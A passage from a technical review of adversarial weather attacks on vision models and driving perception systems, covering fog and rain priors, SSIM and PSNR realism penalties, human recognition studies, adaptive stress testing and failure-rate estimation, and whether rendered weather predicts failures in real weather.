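### Noise patterns, generators and simulators

A procedural prior is a recipe, such as Perlin noise, for textures that resemble a natural effect. It can constrain an attack in two ways. In FogFool, the satellite-image attack by Zhuang and colleagues, the recipe only supplies the starting fog. The search then changes the mask values directly, and the formal limit is that each must stay between 0 and 1:

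C ← G(Π(C + α·sign(m)))

Here C is the mask, m is the accumulated gradient, Π clips to that range, and G is a light blur. Nothing pulls the mask back toward Perlin noise. The small steps and the blur keep it near its starting point, but a longer search with larger steps could turn it into almost any smooth pattern.

This constraint lowers the success rate only slightly. AutoAttack, which changes pixels without any fog, scores only 3 points higher than FogFool in one collection and 0.04 points higher in the other. Zhuang and colleagues also based the strength of the fog on the classifiers' tolerance, using the thickest blend at which most models still kept 90% of their clean accuracy when the fog had not been optimized.

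The stricter way to use a prior is to search over the recipe's inputs, so that the attack can only produce samples of the recipe. Zhuang and colleagues describe a cloud attack by Ma and colleagues that does this by searching over a small network that produces the gradients for Perlin noise, and criticize it because it can't target a chosen wrong label or control cloud density. The lack of density control is a drawback for a test. The inability to target a label may just be a design choice, but it's also what one would expect from a constraint that works, since real weather isn't aimed at a particular label either.

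A learned generator, like that of Wong and Kolter, replaces the recipe with a neural network, and the attack searches over the network's input code. Machiraju and Balasubramanian use this approach in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, with a method modeled on CycleGAN. Such a system trains one network to turn clear pictures into foggy ones and another to turn them back, and it requires that applying both in turn recover the original picture.

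A generator can learn effects that nobody wrote a formula for, such as flat light and wet roads. It rules out whatever looks unlike its training pictures, but it doesn't explicitly model distance or air, so it can draw thin fog on a far hill and thick fog on a near wall if the image still looks foggy overall. *Distracting Downpour* rates this attack two out of three for realism and doesn't use a generator in its own renderer, because generators can't keep weather consistent between frames and viewpoints.

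Testing defenses with generators can also make them look more robust than they are. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, argue that published results for such defenses are too optimistic. Some teams test only on random weather, which doesn't show the worst case. Others test on attacks from the same generator they used to train the defense, so a network can score well by learning patterns specific to that generator without learning anything about rain.

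Defenses have an advantage when they are tested on a simulator they trained on. One study removes this advantage by comparing all the defenses on physics simulators for rain and snow that none of them trained on, using two collections of street-view photographs, but the pictures are only as realistic as the simulators.

### Penalties for looking different from the clean photograph

The rain attack on CLIP also has penalties that its makers describe as enforcing visual realism. One uses SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two pictures x and y:

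SSIM = (2·μₓ·μᵧ + C₁)(2·σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

The μ are the patches' average brightnesses, the σ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The penalty is 1 − SSIM. Another penalty is the sum of squared differences between the internal activations that the two pictures produce in VGG, an older image classifier.

In both cases, the penalty compares the altered picture with the clean photograph. It therefore measures how much the weather has changed the picture, and real weather changes pictures a lot.

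Suppose a patch of a building 100 m away has an average brightness of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In rain of 100 mm per hour, Tremblay and colleagues' formula gives a transmission of about 0.5. If the veil of rain has brightness 0.80, the patch's average rises to 0.55 and its standard deviation halves to 0.05. With the usual constants (0.0001 and 0.0009), SSIM is 0.68 and the penalty is 0.32. Adding faint streaks to the original patch instead, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 5 steps out of 255), gives an SSIM of 0.98 and a penalty of 0.02, even if the streaks run horizontally in still air and stop exactly at the window frames.

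The penalty for real heavy rain is therefore about 17 times the penalty for physically impossible light rain. This favors faint, well-placed patterns, like those in pixel noise, over downpours.

The VGG penalty may also favor patterns specific to CLIP. A downpour that would confuse most networks probably changes VGG's activations too, so it incurs a large penalty. A pattern that changes CLIP's output but leaves VGG's activations unchanged incurs little penalty.

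Ozdag and colleagues use a simpler measure for the same purpose, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 20·log₁₀(255/RMSE), where RMSE is the root of the average squared pixel difference. They write that an ideal test picture looks similar to the original. Their failing fogs have PSNRs from 21.35 down to 8.59, or typical pixel differences of 22 to 95 steps out of 255. Requiring a high PSNR favors gray fog close to the street's brightness, but it can't produce impossible fog here because the renderer has only two settings.

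Penalties like these may not constrain the attack much either. In the rain attack, varying the second-stage penalty weights over a wide range hardly changed the success rate. Its makers conclude that the attack doesn't need fine-tuning. The result also means that nearly all the constraint comes from the six variables, the lights and the mixing weight. The first-stage weights mattered more, because loosening the VGG penalty there gave the second stage a better start.

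One fix would be to replace the clean photograph in the formula with the same photograph under random rain of the same rate, much as the snow attack measures each flake's shift from its random starting place. Heavy rain would then not be penalized more than light rain just for being heavy. SSIM still couldn't distinguish a fitted arrangement of streaks from a random one, because any two random showers also differ in where their streaks fall.

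## What human studies show

SSIM and similar penalties are substitutes for human judgment. Researchers can measure that judgment directly by asking viewers what a picture shows (recognition), whether its weather looks real (believability), or which of two pictures an optimizer altered (discrimination). A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on the others.

People can recognize objects even in very unnatural pictures. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that people were considerably better than networks at naming objects under "eidolon" distortions, a kind of scrambling rarely seen in daily life. It also found a similar gap with random noise, and one possible explanation it gives is that people may see the noise as a layer in front of the object, while networks may treat it as part of the object's texture. If people do see through such layers, they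 should be able to name an object behind one whether or not the layer looks like snow.

Discrimination tests can also mislead about believability. If a renderer drew every snowflake as a white square, viewers couldn't tell optimized squares from random ones, but they wouldn't take either for snow. Conversely, the search in the 2020 ImageNet-UA snow attack tended to make flakes fainter, so viewers might pick out the optimized picture by its lighter snow and still find both believable. A discrimination test is therefore relevant to believability only if viewers already accept the random weather as real.

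### Recognition in ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how well people recognized pictures altered by the eight core attacks in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA, at medium strength. They recruited raters through a commercial labeling platform and asked them to pick the correct label for each picture from several options. The instructions said that one of the labels was present, and raters could search the web for labels they didn't know. They could also mark a picture as too corrupted, but were asked to do so only if necessary. Four people rated each picture, spending about four seconds on it, and the majority vote determined the result.

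The last column below is the remainder, presumably pictures for which the vote went to a wrong label.

| Effect | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean picture) | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Gabor (wavy noise) | 93.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| JPEG (compression artifacts) | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Kaleidoscope (colored polygons) | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 92.6% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
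| Elastic (warping) | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Wood (concentric rings) | 91.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Glitch (shifted color bars) | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Snow has the second-lowest score. Kaufmann and colleagues don't state how many pictures they used, but every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be with 500 pictures per row. If that is the number, the 5.4-point gap between clean and snowy pictures is about 3.3 standard errors, so the snow almost certainly made people less accurate. The 1.4-point gap between snow and Wood could be due to chance.

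In the middle column, raters put clean pictures in the "corrupted or ambiguous" group more often than pictures from six of the eight attacks, so that answer probably reflects confusing photographs or hasty clicks as well as damage from the attack. The paper also reports 200 classes for the test set in one place and 100 in another.

Even so, the main result holds. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 0.1% of pictures in optimized snow of this strength, while people correctly classify 90%. Pictures in which the labelled object is no longer recognizable can therefore explain at most about 10 points of the classifier's fall from 76% accuracy.

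These raters weren't asked whether the snow looked real, and they saw no random snow for comparison. The study also doesn't cover the strongest snow setting, or fog or blur at any setting.

### Claims that rest on inspection or automatic scores

*Distracting Downpour* describes its optimized weather as "visually indistinguishable" from random weather. Its evidence is example pictures in which the flakes hardly change position between the random and optimized versions. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test with viewers.

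The claim is probably true for the default snow. The search takes small steps, which keep each flake close to its starting point. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flake two units away shifts by under 4 pixels sideways or vertically, and a viewer doesn't know where it started. Viewers could detect the optimization only from a collective pattern among the 3,000 flakes. The argument is weaker for the variant that changes color and transparency more freely, because viewers can see brightness directly. Both variants are compared with the renderer's own random snow, which isn't fully realistic.

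*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, the 2026 rain attack on CLIP, uses only automatic scores. Besides the SSIM and VGG penalties, it uses the language model GPT-4o to rate captions for accuracy, confident tone and consistency with reference captions, or to mark answers as right or wrong. These judgments measure how badly the attacked model did, not whether the rain looks like rain or whether a person could still see the object through it.

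Testing human recognition is particularly important here because the rain layer can replace most of the photograph. People may also get some of the pictures wrong that the CLIP models get wrong, and a recognition test like the one for ImageNet-UA would show how many.

Another 2026 attack, described in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, adds optimized cloud and haze to satellite images to mislead systems that retrieve information about them. The researchers sent the optimized image to 39 AI models that accept images and asked each whether the cloud looked synthetic or fully natural. Of the 37 that gave a valid answer, 19 chose synthetic and 18 natural. The paper takes this to mean that the image is "visually ambiguous" to current models.

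An even split means less here than in a two-picture test, where guessing gives 50% by design, because a judge who sees one picture may lean toward one answer whatever the picture shows. Interpreting the vote requires knowing how often the same 37 models would call a genuine cloudy photograph synthetic. If they did so 19 times, the optimized cloud would be as convincing as a real one, but if they did so only twice, the attack would be fairly easy to spot. Even with that comparison, the vote would measure what AI models notice, not what people notice.

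Zhuang and colleagues set the strength of their satellite fog by the classifiers' tolerance, which involves no human judgment.

### How much corruption people tolerate

Other studies measure how far a picture can deteriorate before people can no longer recognize what it shows. The usual task comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Geirhos and colleagues. Viewers see a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that cuts off further processing in the brain, and then choose a category. The short exposure makes it fairer to compare people with a network that processes the picture in one pass.

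*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used this task to write requirements for vision systems. About 2,000 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform decided whether ImageNet photographs contained a car. The study tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each. Five people judged each picture, for a total of 80,000 answers.

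Settings such as "blur radius 4" affect different photographs differently, so Hu and colleagues put every change on one scale, based on visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much of a picture's visible detail survives an alteration. The visual change is 1 − VIF, so 0 means an undamaged picture and 1 means no visible detail is left. They sorted the pictures by visual change and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals, and the point where people stopped giving the same answer to the altered picture as to the original, whether or not it was correct.

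| Change to the ImageNet photographs | Accuracy starts to fall at | Answers start to change at |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |

People can therefore still spot a car when blur has removed nearly all the fine detail. The thresholds depend on the images, though. For the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, the accuracy threshold for frost is 0.61.

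None of the 13 classifiers met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence, but they came close. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.61% to 99.21% over the tolerated range of blur, and from 99.57% to 99.07% for frost. Deciding whether a picture shows a car is easy, which leaves little room for a gap.

The gap is much larger with 16 categories. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals from 7,718 people. For each of 14 corruptions, they averaged accuracy over the full range of visual change, from 0 to 1. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 43% on frost, 47% on glass blur and 53% on median blur. People averaged about 81%, 82% and 84%, as calculated from the published ratios between the network's scores and theirs.

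The largest remaining gap between people and networks was on blur. Retraining the ResNet-50 on a set drawn from about 12,000 photographs raised its frost average to 58%, so part of the gap comes from missing training data. The three best networks were more accurate than people under heavy Gaussian noise (visual change above 0.85).

Neither study includes fog, rain or snow. Frost on a lens is the nearest weather effect, and lower contrast is the nearest thing to fog.

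### Turning a human threshold into a limit on an attack

A measured threshold could replace the judgment that Kang and colleagues apparently used to cap ε. The attack would have to satisfy

1 − VIF(x, A(x, δ)) ≤ τ

where τ is the visual change at which people start to fail. VIF treats damage as a local loss of contrast plus random noise. That is close to what fog does, but a poor description of opaque snowflakes.

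For one small patch of the photograph at one level of detail, the visual change caused by fog is

1 − log(1 + t²σ²/2) / log(1 + σ²/2)

Here t is the transmission, σ is the patch's standard deviation in steps out of 255, and the 2 is a customary allowance for noise in human vision. For a patch with σ = 25.5 on a building 50 m away, borrowing the contrast threshold of 0.77 for τ gives a minimum transmission of 0.093, which corresponds to a visibility of about 63 m. The stricter threshold of 0.28, where answers start to change, raises the minimum transmission to 0.44 and the minimum visibility to about 183 m.

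A limit based on human failure is in meters, unlike ε. But it changes threefold depending on which of two reasonable definitions of failure is used, and both thresholds come from a car-spotting task with changes in contrast. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with fog and with the objects that the system must recognize.

The thresholds may not hold for optimized pictures, because Hu and colleagues drew their settings at random and so measured damage spread in ordinary ways. Suppose a car fills 10% of a picture whose detail is evenly spread. A fog that erases the car and leaves the rest untouched causes a visual change of only about 0.1, well under any threshold in the table, but no one can see the car. Applying the limit to each patch separately would prevent this, but it is safer to rerun the recognition test on the optimized pictures and count a model's error only where people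 still give the right answer.

### A two-picture test with numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether viewers can tell optimized snow from random snow. It renders both on each photograph, with the same number of flakes and the same limit. It then shows viewers the two versions side by side, in random order, and asks which one a program altered to fool a computer. The figures that follow are invented.

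Viewers choose correctly in 115 of 200 pairs, or 57.5%. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/200) = 3.5 points, so the result is about 2.1 standard errors above chance. Guessing would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, in about one of 25 such tests, so viewers probably noticed some difference.

Viewers didn't notice much, scoring 57.5%. If they either spot the altered picture or guess at random, the share s that they spot satisfies s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.575, so s = 15%. The 95% range for the score is about 51% to 64%, so s could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%.

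Now suppose the team stops after 20 pairs with 12 correct. The score is higher, at 60%, but the standard error is 11 points, and guessing produces 12 or more correct answers a quarter of the time. The 95% range runs from roughly 39% to 81%, so viewers may see no difference or may spot most of the altered pictures. The team therefore can't report that the two kinds of snow are indistinguishable just because the result was not significant.

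To support that claim, the team has to decide beforehand the highest score that counts as practically indistinguishable, then collect enough answers to rule out a higher one. With a limit of 55%, it needs about 620 pairs to have an 80% chance of success if viewers are guessing. The answers should also come from many people and cover many photographs, because 200 answers from two people are weak evidence about anyone else.

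Shen and colleagues describe a similar procedure for corruptions. Viewers see corrupted pictures and say whether the same program made them, and a binomial test checks whether they beat chance. Shen and colleagues report reaching significance for a pair of corruptions in less than a minute. That speed helps when the corruptions look different, but when viewers do no better than chance, a short test has the same weakness as the 20-pair example.

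Other results from Shen and colleagues show that optimized weather could pass such a test and still be harmful. People's accuracy declined in much the same way under Gaussian and uniform noise, and Shen and colleagues expect an average person to struggle to tell noise types apart. Most of the networks were nevertheless more robust to uniform noise. They also point out the reverse case, in which two corruptions look very different but impair human recognition equally.

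### Still pictures, and judgment without measurement

All of these studies used still pictures, which probably makes unrealistic weather easier to accept. If fog were optimized separately for each video frame, a patch of it could change shape 30 times a second. Each frame might look real, but the video would flicker in a way real fog doesn't. Hu and colleagues chose their corruptions using a checklist of hazards for vision systems, and they dropped the entries that involve time because a change to a single image can't represent them.

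People probably recognize objects through snow more easily in video than in still images. Snowflakes that cover a cyclist's head in one frame have moved by the next, so a viewer can piece the cyclist together from several frames. Recognition scores on stills may therefore understate what a driver can see through real snow.

Viewers also cannot check the physics. Suppose a picture shows fog with a transmission of 0.55 at 20 m and 0.22 at 100 m. In uniform fog, the second value would have to be 0.05. The contrast between a car 100 m away and the road is therefore more than four times too strong, but most people would not notice. Even if everyone on a panel called the picture real, that would show only that the fog is believable, not that it is physically correct.

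Viewers are likely to make the opposite error with rain. Accurately rendered streaks are faint at ordinary shutter speeds and hard to see in many photographs. Viewers who expect long white streaks might well prefer an exaggerated rendering to a correct one.

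## How likely the worst cases are, and whether they match failures in real bad weather

Viewers can judge whether a picture looks real, but not how often the weather it shows occurs. Estimating the risk requires the probability of each weather condition and evidence that models that fail in rendered weather also fail in real weather.

### Three searches with different answers

Let w be a full description of the conditions, including the visibility, the light and the position of every raindrop, and let p(w) be the probability of meeting those conditions in use.

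| Search | What it looks for | Uses p(w)? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | The δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that gives the highest loss | No |
| Likeliest-failure search | The w with the highest p(w) among those where the model fails | Yes |
| Failure-rate estimate | The integral of p(w) over every w where the model fails | Yes |

Suppose a driving model fails in fog with 20 m visibility, which occurs on its routes for 2 minutes a year, and in fog with 150 m visibility and a low sun, which occurs for 3 hours a year (invented figures). A worst-case search would probably return the 20 m fog, because it hides the most. A search for the most likely failure would return the sunlit fog. A failure-rate estimate would count both, giving 3 hours and 2 minutes a year.

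*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides safety testing into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating the probability is the most informative. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a tester who has mapped the failing conditions can also identify a single failure and pick the most likely one. A search for a single failure doesn't give the probability, because such searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

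### Adaptive stress testing

The main method for finding the likeliest failure is adaptive stress testing. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where the s are successive states of a simulation, the a are disturbances such as gusts or sensor errors, and E is the set of states that count as failures. At each step a learning program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the system has failed. The program earns the logarithm of the probability at every step and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program learns to reach a failure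 through the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find.

The method needs only the system's inputs and outputs, and it is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a version for ships, with weather loads among the possible disturbances.

### A search through simulated rain

In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied adaptive stress testing to a car's perception system in rain. The system uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, so the results don't directly describe cameras. It detects vehicles in the point cloud, tracks them over time and predicts where they will go.

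The researchers started from 123 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in clear weather, and added rain with a simulator called LISA. For a given rain rate, LISA removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false ones where the laser would bounce off drops. The search tried up to 2,000 sequences of simulated rain per scene, returning more often to the promising ones. A run counted as a failure if the system lost track of a vehicle, misplaced one by more than 2 m, or predicted five paths for it that all ended more than 15 m from its true position. Failures that also occurred without rain didn't count.

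The table compares this search with random rain given the same number of tries, and with an attack called ISO, which removes the points most important to the detector regardless of how unlikely they are to be lost.

| Method | Rain rate (mm per hour) | Scenes with a failure | Average observations of the vehicle up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rain | 5 to 15 | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Stress testing | 5 to 15 | 31.7% | 8.6 |
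| Random rain | 20 to 40 | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Stress testing | 20 to 40 | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| ISO | None | 69.1% | 5.8 |

ISO finds the most failures, all of them in tracking, but Delecki and colleagues consider its changes unlikely to occur in the real world. When they counted only wrong predictions, stress testing found failures in 29.3% of scenes and random rain in 21.9%. In one of these failures, a car in the next lane drove straight ahead, but the system predicted that it would cut in front, which could have caused needless hard braking.

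Random light rain caused a failure in about a fifth of the scenes, so finding many of these failures doesn't require a search. The random runs could also have given a failure rate for each scene. For example, 40 failures in 2,000 tries would be a rate of about 2%. But the results list only whether each scene had any failure.

"Likely" also has a narrow meaning here, because the probabilities cover only how the laser scatters at a given rain rate. Delecki and colleagues do not describe weighting the rates by how often they occur, so the search does not penalize rain of 40 mm per hour for being rare.

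In a simpler test from the same work, every laser point on one car had a 10% chance of vanishing. Losing a particular set of n of the m points therefore had probability 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m−n), and each additional lost point made the outcome nine times less likely. The search found a failure that removed 15 points, compared with 112 for ISO. The car lost no points in the first steps and then lost the 15 from its front, which turned the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees.

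Ordinary draws from this model look quite different. On a car with 200 points, the single most probable outcome is that none vanish, but its probability is only about 7 in 10 billion, and a typical draw loses around 20. With many variables, a search for the likeliest failure can therefore return an oddly tidy pattern that will practically never happen, while the failures that do happen are spread over a huge number of messier patterns.

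No later study appears to have run a likelihood-weighted search over rain in camera images.

### From a failure rate to hours of driving

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw conditions from p(w) and count failures. Estimating a probability P with a relative error e takes about (1 − P)/(P·e²) independent runs. For a probability of 0.001 and a relative error of 1%, that is about 10 million runs (*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, 2019).

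Rare-event simulation reduces this number. Its commonest form, importance sampling, draws conditions from another distribution q(w) that produces failures more often, and then corrects for the exaggeration:

P ≈ (1/N) · Σ fail(wᵢ) · p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and fail(wᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used an adaptive version to estimate the probability of an accident on a simulated highway, and it was 2 to 20 times faster than direct sampling.

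Suppose dense fog is present for 0.1% of a camera system's driving time, and the system fails on one frame in 2,000 in that fog (these figures are again invented). At 10 frames per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames, of which 36 are in dense fog. That gives 0.018 failing frames per hour, or about one per 56 hours of driving.

Failures rarely come one frame at a time, because fog hardly changes in a tenth of a second. If they come in runs of 10 frames, there is one run per 556 hours, and each leaves the car without a correct detection for a full second, in which it travels 15 m at 54 km/h. A tracker that stores recent detections could easily compensate for a single bad frame, so the number of runs probably matters more for safety than the number of failing frames.

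Importance sampling would greatly reduce the number of frames needed to measure the fog failures. Direct sampling takes about 200 million frames, or 5,600 hours of driving, to measure them to within 10%. Testing only in dense fog and multiplying the result by 0.001 takes about 200,000 frames, or 5.6 hours.

Both numbers assume independent frames, which is too optimistic. If the figure of one in 2,000 came from 10 failures in 20,000 foggy frames (about 33 minutes of fog), and all 10 belonged to one run, the evidence is a single event. The 95% range for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be from one episode per 100 hours to one per 22,000 hours.

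A gradient attack that succeeds on 80% of images doesn't give either the 56-hour or the 556-hour figure, because the same success rate is possible whether failures occur on one foggy frame in 20 or one in a billion. A tester also can't use the optimized fogs in the importance-sampling formula, because the gradient search doesn't draw them from a known distribution q.

Long sequences make importance sampling harder. According to *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), the method works better for sudden errors than for the accumulated errors behind many driving failures. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) studied a camera-based automatic braking system. They considered simulated camera images too unlike real ones, so they replaced the camera and detector with a statistical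 model of the detector's mistakes. This avoids rendering the weather, but applying it to fog requires knowing how often the real detector errs in real fog.

### Where the probabilities could come from

One source is the weather station visibility records mentioned earlier. Their hours of fog need adjusting because fog on a valley road can be thicker than at the nearest station, and because people drive less in fog. Rain gauges give rain rates, but an hourly total doesn't show bursts. Ten millimeters in an hour can mean steady moderate rain, or ten minutes at 60 mm per hour and then no rain.

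Fleet data (recordings from vehicles already in use) reflect the vehicles' actual routes and hours. However, the recordings cluster by route and weather, their failures may be correlated, and a software update can change the failure rate, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) presents a way to estimate weather from a camera image as a probability distribution over weather settings, since several combinations of settings can fit the same image.

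*DeepQTest* (Lu, 2023) put recorded weather into a driving simulator to make the conditions and their changes over time realistic, while a learning program searched for situations in which the car behaved badly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats the whole operating environment as a probability distribution. In its example, a system that detects people on railway tracks with 99.9999% sensitivity misses at most one person in a million, a figure that is meaningful only for the environment where the system operates.

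These sources describe weather with a few quantities, such as visibility, rain rate and brightness, and none gives a probability for a fine spatial pattern. In a simplified version of the ImageNet-UA fog, each of the roughly 66,000 offsets is independently up or down with equal chances. Every pattern then has the same probability, 2 to the power of −66,000, so ranking patterns by likelihood can't distinguish harmless ones from those found by a search.

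Treating some fogs as more likely than others would help only if the probabilities came from measurements of real air. Even then, the ranking would depend on which variable the renderer uses to describe fog. The same probability distribution peaks at a different fog when its density is written over visibility instead of attenuation coefficients, so the most likely fog that causes a failure changes too.

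A group of patterns can have a usable probability. A tester can fix the visibility, draw many random patterns and measure the share that fail. If none of 1,000 fails, the true share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Multiplying that limit by the recorded hours at that visibility gives an upper bound on failing time, provided the random patterns resemble real fog.

### Fog at fixed visibility in two recent tests

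Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path and explains it in a sentence, for example that it is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking. They altered the camera images of 1,996 recorded driving situations in eight ways, including two levels of rendered fog. They rendered the fog with the usual scattering formula and did not optimize it. They set the coefficient α to 0.3 for light fog, which they equate with about 500 m visibility, and 0.7 for dense fog, about 100 m.

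These values are inconsistent because visibility is inversely proportional to the attenuation coefficient. If a coefficient of 0.3 gives a visibility of 500 m, 0.7 gives about 214 m, whatever the unit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj give no unit and don't explain where they got the distances to objects, so it is unclear how thick the fog was.

| Condition | Average path error | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m |
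|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Very faint pixel noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |

The average path hardly got worse, but dense fog changed a third of the explanations. Faint noise had no significant effect on path error, yet it changed as many explanations as light fog did. Any change of wording counted as a changed explanation. About a sixth of explanations apparently change after almost any small alteration, so only the additional changes in dense fog suggest that fog itself had an effect.

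The last column looks more alarming than it is. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compare the 5 m threshold to leaving a lane at highway speed, but their measure seems to combine the shifts of all 64 points along the path. It can't be the average shift per point, because it averages about 10 m over all eight alterations. The clean and altered paths are each about 2 m from the true path, so on average they are at most about 4 m apart. A combined shift of 5 m over 64 points is typically about 0.6 m per point.

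When the explanation changed, the path moved about five times as far as when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using changed explanations as a warning sign, although a car in real fog has no clean image to compare with. They acknowledge that they altered each frame independently and that the model's errors never affected its later inputs.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, set their fog more carefully. They estimated distances in 1,000 photographs and rendered fog at eight visibilities from 250 m down to about 2 m. Five small models that answer questions about images then had to name an object in a marked box, choosing from four options. Accuracy stayed close to its clean value at 62.5 m and lost half its margin over guessing at 12 to 16 m. (They define visibility as 3.912/β instead of about 3/β, so their distances are about a quarter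 shorter on the scale used earlier.)

They also matched the standard ImageNet-C fog to their scale by the contrast it preserves. Its five severities correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 m, at which every model stayed within 5 points of its clean accuracy. A test that stops at the standard severities would therefore miss the collapse. This result depends on the objects being close, since the typical scene was about 14 m deep. The effect of fog depends on the ratio of distance to visibility, so a car 60 m away might disappear at 50 to 70 m visibility, which overlaps the standard range.

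### Do models that fail in rendered weather fail in real weather?

Neither of those tests used real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared rendered and real weather using many models that label every pixel of a street scene. They scored each model on clear photographs with ImageNet-C effects added at the middle severity, and on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores on rendered images perfectly predict those on real ones.

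| Rendered effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Average of all 15 effects | All conditions | 0.759 |

Rendered snow predicts the ranking in real snow well, although the two look quite different to people. Rendered fog predicts the ranking in real fog poorly, and rendered frost predicts it better. This may be partly because the standard rendered fog ignores distance.

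The high average correlation isn't enough to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. The 15 effects include noise and compression, so the average may be high partly because good models tend to do well on everything. A correlation also doesn't measure how often models fail. It could be perfect even if every model made ten times as many errors in real snow as in rendered snow.

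In one study, training on rendered fog did not improve detection in real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* tested detectors on 1,140 real foggy photographs, using mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1. A detector trained only on clear weather scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for one trained on rendered fog of a single density and 0.059 for one trained on mixed densities. The single-density detector had scored 0.319 in rendered fog with 150 m visibility, but that performance did not carry over to the real photographs. Those photographs also came from another region, so fog doesn't explain the whole drop.

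The same study found that more realistic-looking fog did not measurably improve the detectors trained on it. In 440 comparisons of rendered fogs with the same visibility, 22 people preferred the study's own fog to an older method's 93% of the time. Detectors trained first on rendered fog and then on real fog scored 0.272 with the preferred kind and 0.279 with the other, a difference within the variation between training runs.

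Laser scans are a counterexample, as *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) reports that training on simulated fog improved several detectors in real dense fog. *SynFog* compares photographs of a color chart, taken in a fog chamber as the fog thinned, with a reconstruction of the chamber in a graphics program. Its full simulation of light and camera followed the real change in each color channel, but the simple scattering formula did not.

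In *A-BDD* (2024), a classifier trained on real weather photographs labeled 46% of pictures with the lightest rendered rain as fog and only about 10% as rain. The fog label is understandable because distant drops act like thin fog, but the pictures evidently lacked features that the classifier uses to recognize real rain. *RealWeather* (2026) names several effects that simulation-based methods struggle with, including drops on the windshield, splashing water and reflections on wet roads. Real failures caused by reflections are outside the perturbation set of any attack that only draws streaks.

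Even a nearly perfect rendering may not show whether a model would fail on the real scene. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) shows that a rendered image is guaranteed to produce the same output as its real counterpart only if the two differ by less than the change the model can withstand. Shifts of at most about 10 levels out of 255 changed nearly every prediction of Zhuang and colleagues' satellite classifiers, so a renderer would have to match a real photograph more closely than that for the guarantee to hold.

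### The comparison nobody has made

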